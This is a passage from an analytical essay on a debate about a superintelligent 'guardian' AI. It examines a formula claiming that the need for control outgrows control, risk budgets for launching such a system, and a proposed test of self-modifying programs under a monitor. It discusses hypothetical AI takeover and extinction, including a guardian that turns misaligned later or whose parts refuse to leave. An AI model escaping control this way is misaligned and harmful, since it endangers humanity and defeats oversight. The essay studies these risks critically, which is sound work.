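Petillo drew two claims from this. One is that *b* is larger than *a*, so the need for control grows faster than control itself. The other is that an AI with a capability below 1 is too weak to prevent disaster, for instance by stopping somebody else from building a dangerous one. He admitted that he didn't know what would count as proof of either claim.

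The formula helps sort the objections. Dakara's layers of defence challenge the first claim. His suggestion that the guardian could limit its own complexity challenges the second, because doing so would keep *x* low. Petillo replied that somebody else would then build a system without such limits, and the limited one would be too weak to matter.

But the number 1 has no meaning outside the formula. The curve always crosses zero there because both terms equal 1. If control started with a tenfold advantage, the formula would be y = 10x − x². The impact would then peak at 5 and stay positive up to 10, although *b* would still be larger than *a*. An AI with a capability of 2 would score 16 instead of −2. So even if the first claim is true, it shows only that an AI can become too capable to be beneficial, not that this would happen before it could protect anyone.

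The formula also contains no baseline for the danger that people face without AI, so a guardian gets the same score in a peaceful world as in one on the brink of a deadly pandemic. Petillo's formula can therefore describe how control might fail, but it can't be used to decide whether to accept a guardian.

### How much danger a guardian may add

A comparison with a world without a guardian needs three numbers. Suppose that over the next century humanity has a 10% risk of extinction if nobody builds a guardian. With a guardian, outside dangers carry a risk of only 2%. The third number is the risk *g* that the guardian itself adds, including the risk that it stays willing to help for a while and then changes. The guardian reduces the total risk if:

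2% + g < 10%

It therefore helps only if its own added risk stays below about 8%. If the two risks are independent, the exact limit is slightly higher, at 8.2%, because extinction can happen only once.

| Risk that the guardian adds | Total risk with the guardian | Compared with no guardian (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 8 points better |
| 3% | 4.9% | 5.1 points better |
| 8% | 9.8% | 0.2 points better |
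| 20% | 21.6% | 11.6 points worse |

All of these figures are invented, but they show what each side has to establish. Landry needs to show only that a guardian has more than about an 8% chance of destroying humanity within the century, which is less than the certainty he claims. If every other premise of the theory were certain, a one-in-twelve chance that the fifth was true and took effect in that time would be roughly enough. But he does have to justify a probability that high, and the argument's plausibility doesn't justify it, because a plausible argument can have only a 1% chance of being right.

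Dakara has to show that the guardian's added risk is below 8%, and that its safeguards would not share a flaw. He also has to defend the 10% and 2% estimates. If people could reduce the risk from 10% to 4% with better disease monitoring, treaties and weaker AI systems, that would be the fairer baseline, and the guardian could add only about 2%. The guardian would also lose much of its advantage if it reduced outside dangers to 6% instead of 2%.

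The 8% limit applies to a guardian that starts out aligned, which nobody deciding whether to build one can take for granted. Suppose a misaligned system would certainly kill everyone. Even if an aligned one added no risk, the developers would need to be about 92% sure of aligning it for building it to reduce the total risk. If an aligned one added 3%, they would need to be about 95% sure. Dakara could reasonably set this uncertainty aside when discussing whether alignment is enough, but a developer deciding whether to launch has to account for it.

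The period over which the risks are compared also matters, because Landry expects the disaster over something like the next few hundred years. Suppose the risk is 10% per century without a guardian and 2% per century with one, until the guardian's growing parts kill everyone in year 300. After 200 years, the total risk is 19% without the guardian and 4% with it. After 300 years, it is about 27% without the guardian and 100% with it. A comparison that ended after one or two centuries would wrongly favor the guardian.

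This is why it matters that Dakara's guardian leaves after 20 years. If it could hand over technology that kept outside dangers at 2% for the rest of the century, its whole risk allowance of 8.2% could apply to those 20 years. That would permit a yearly risk of about one in 235, compared with about one in 1,175 if it stayed for the whole century. But this advantage depends on the guardian leaving, and Landry doubts that all of its parts would go.

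*Lenses of Control* proposes that developers should have to prove safety, rather than the public having to prove danger. This rule could prevent the launch even if the theory remained unproven. Dakara would reply that refusing a guardian also exposes people to danger. That reply becomes stronger as the risk without a guardian rises, but it is weak if people can wait and learn more while that risk is low.

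Petillo and Dakara ended their part of the discussion agreeing that the relative strength of the two forces was an open question. Petillo wanted people to investigate it rigorously instead of assuming there was no problem. Researchers could begin with programs that copy and modify themselves under the supervision of a monitor. If the share of unwanted variants rose as the population grew from a thousand programs to a million, even when the monitor's computing power grew in proportion, that would be some evidence for the fifth premise. If the share stayed level or fell, that would be some evidence for the guardian argument, although a million small programs would still be a long way from a superintelligence.
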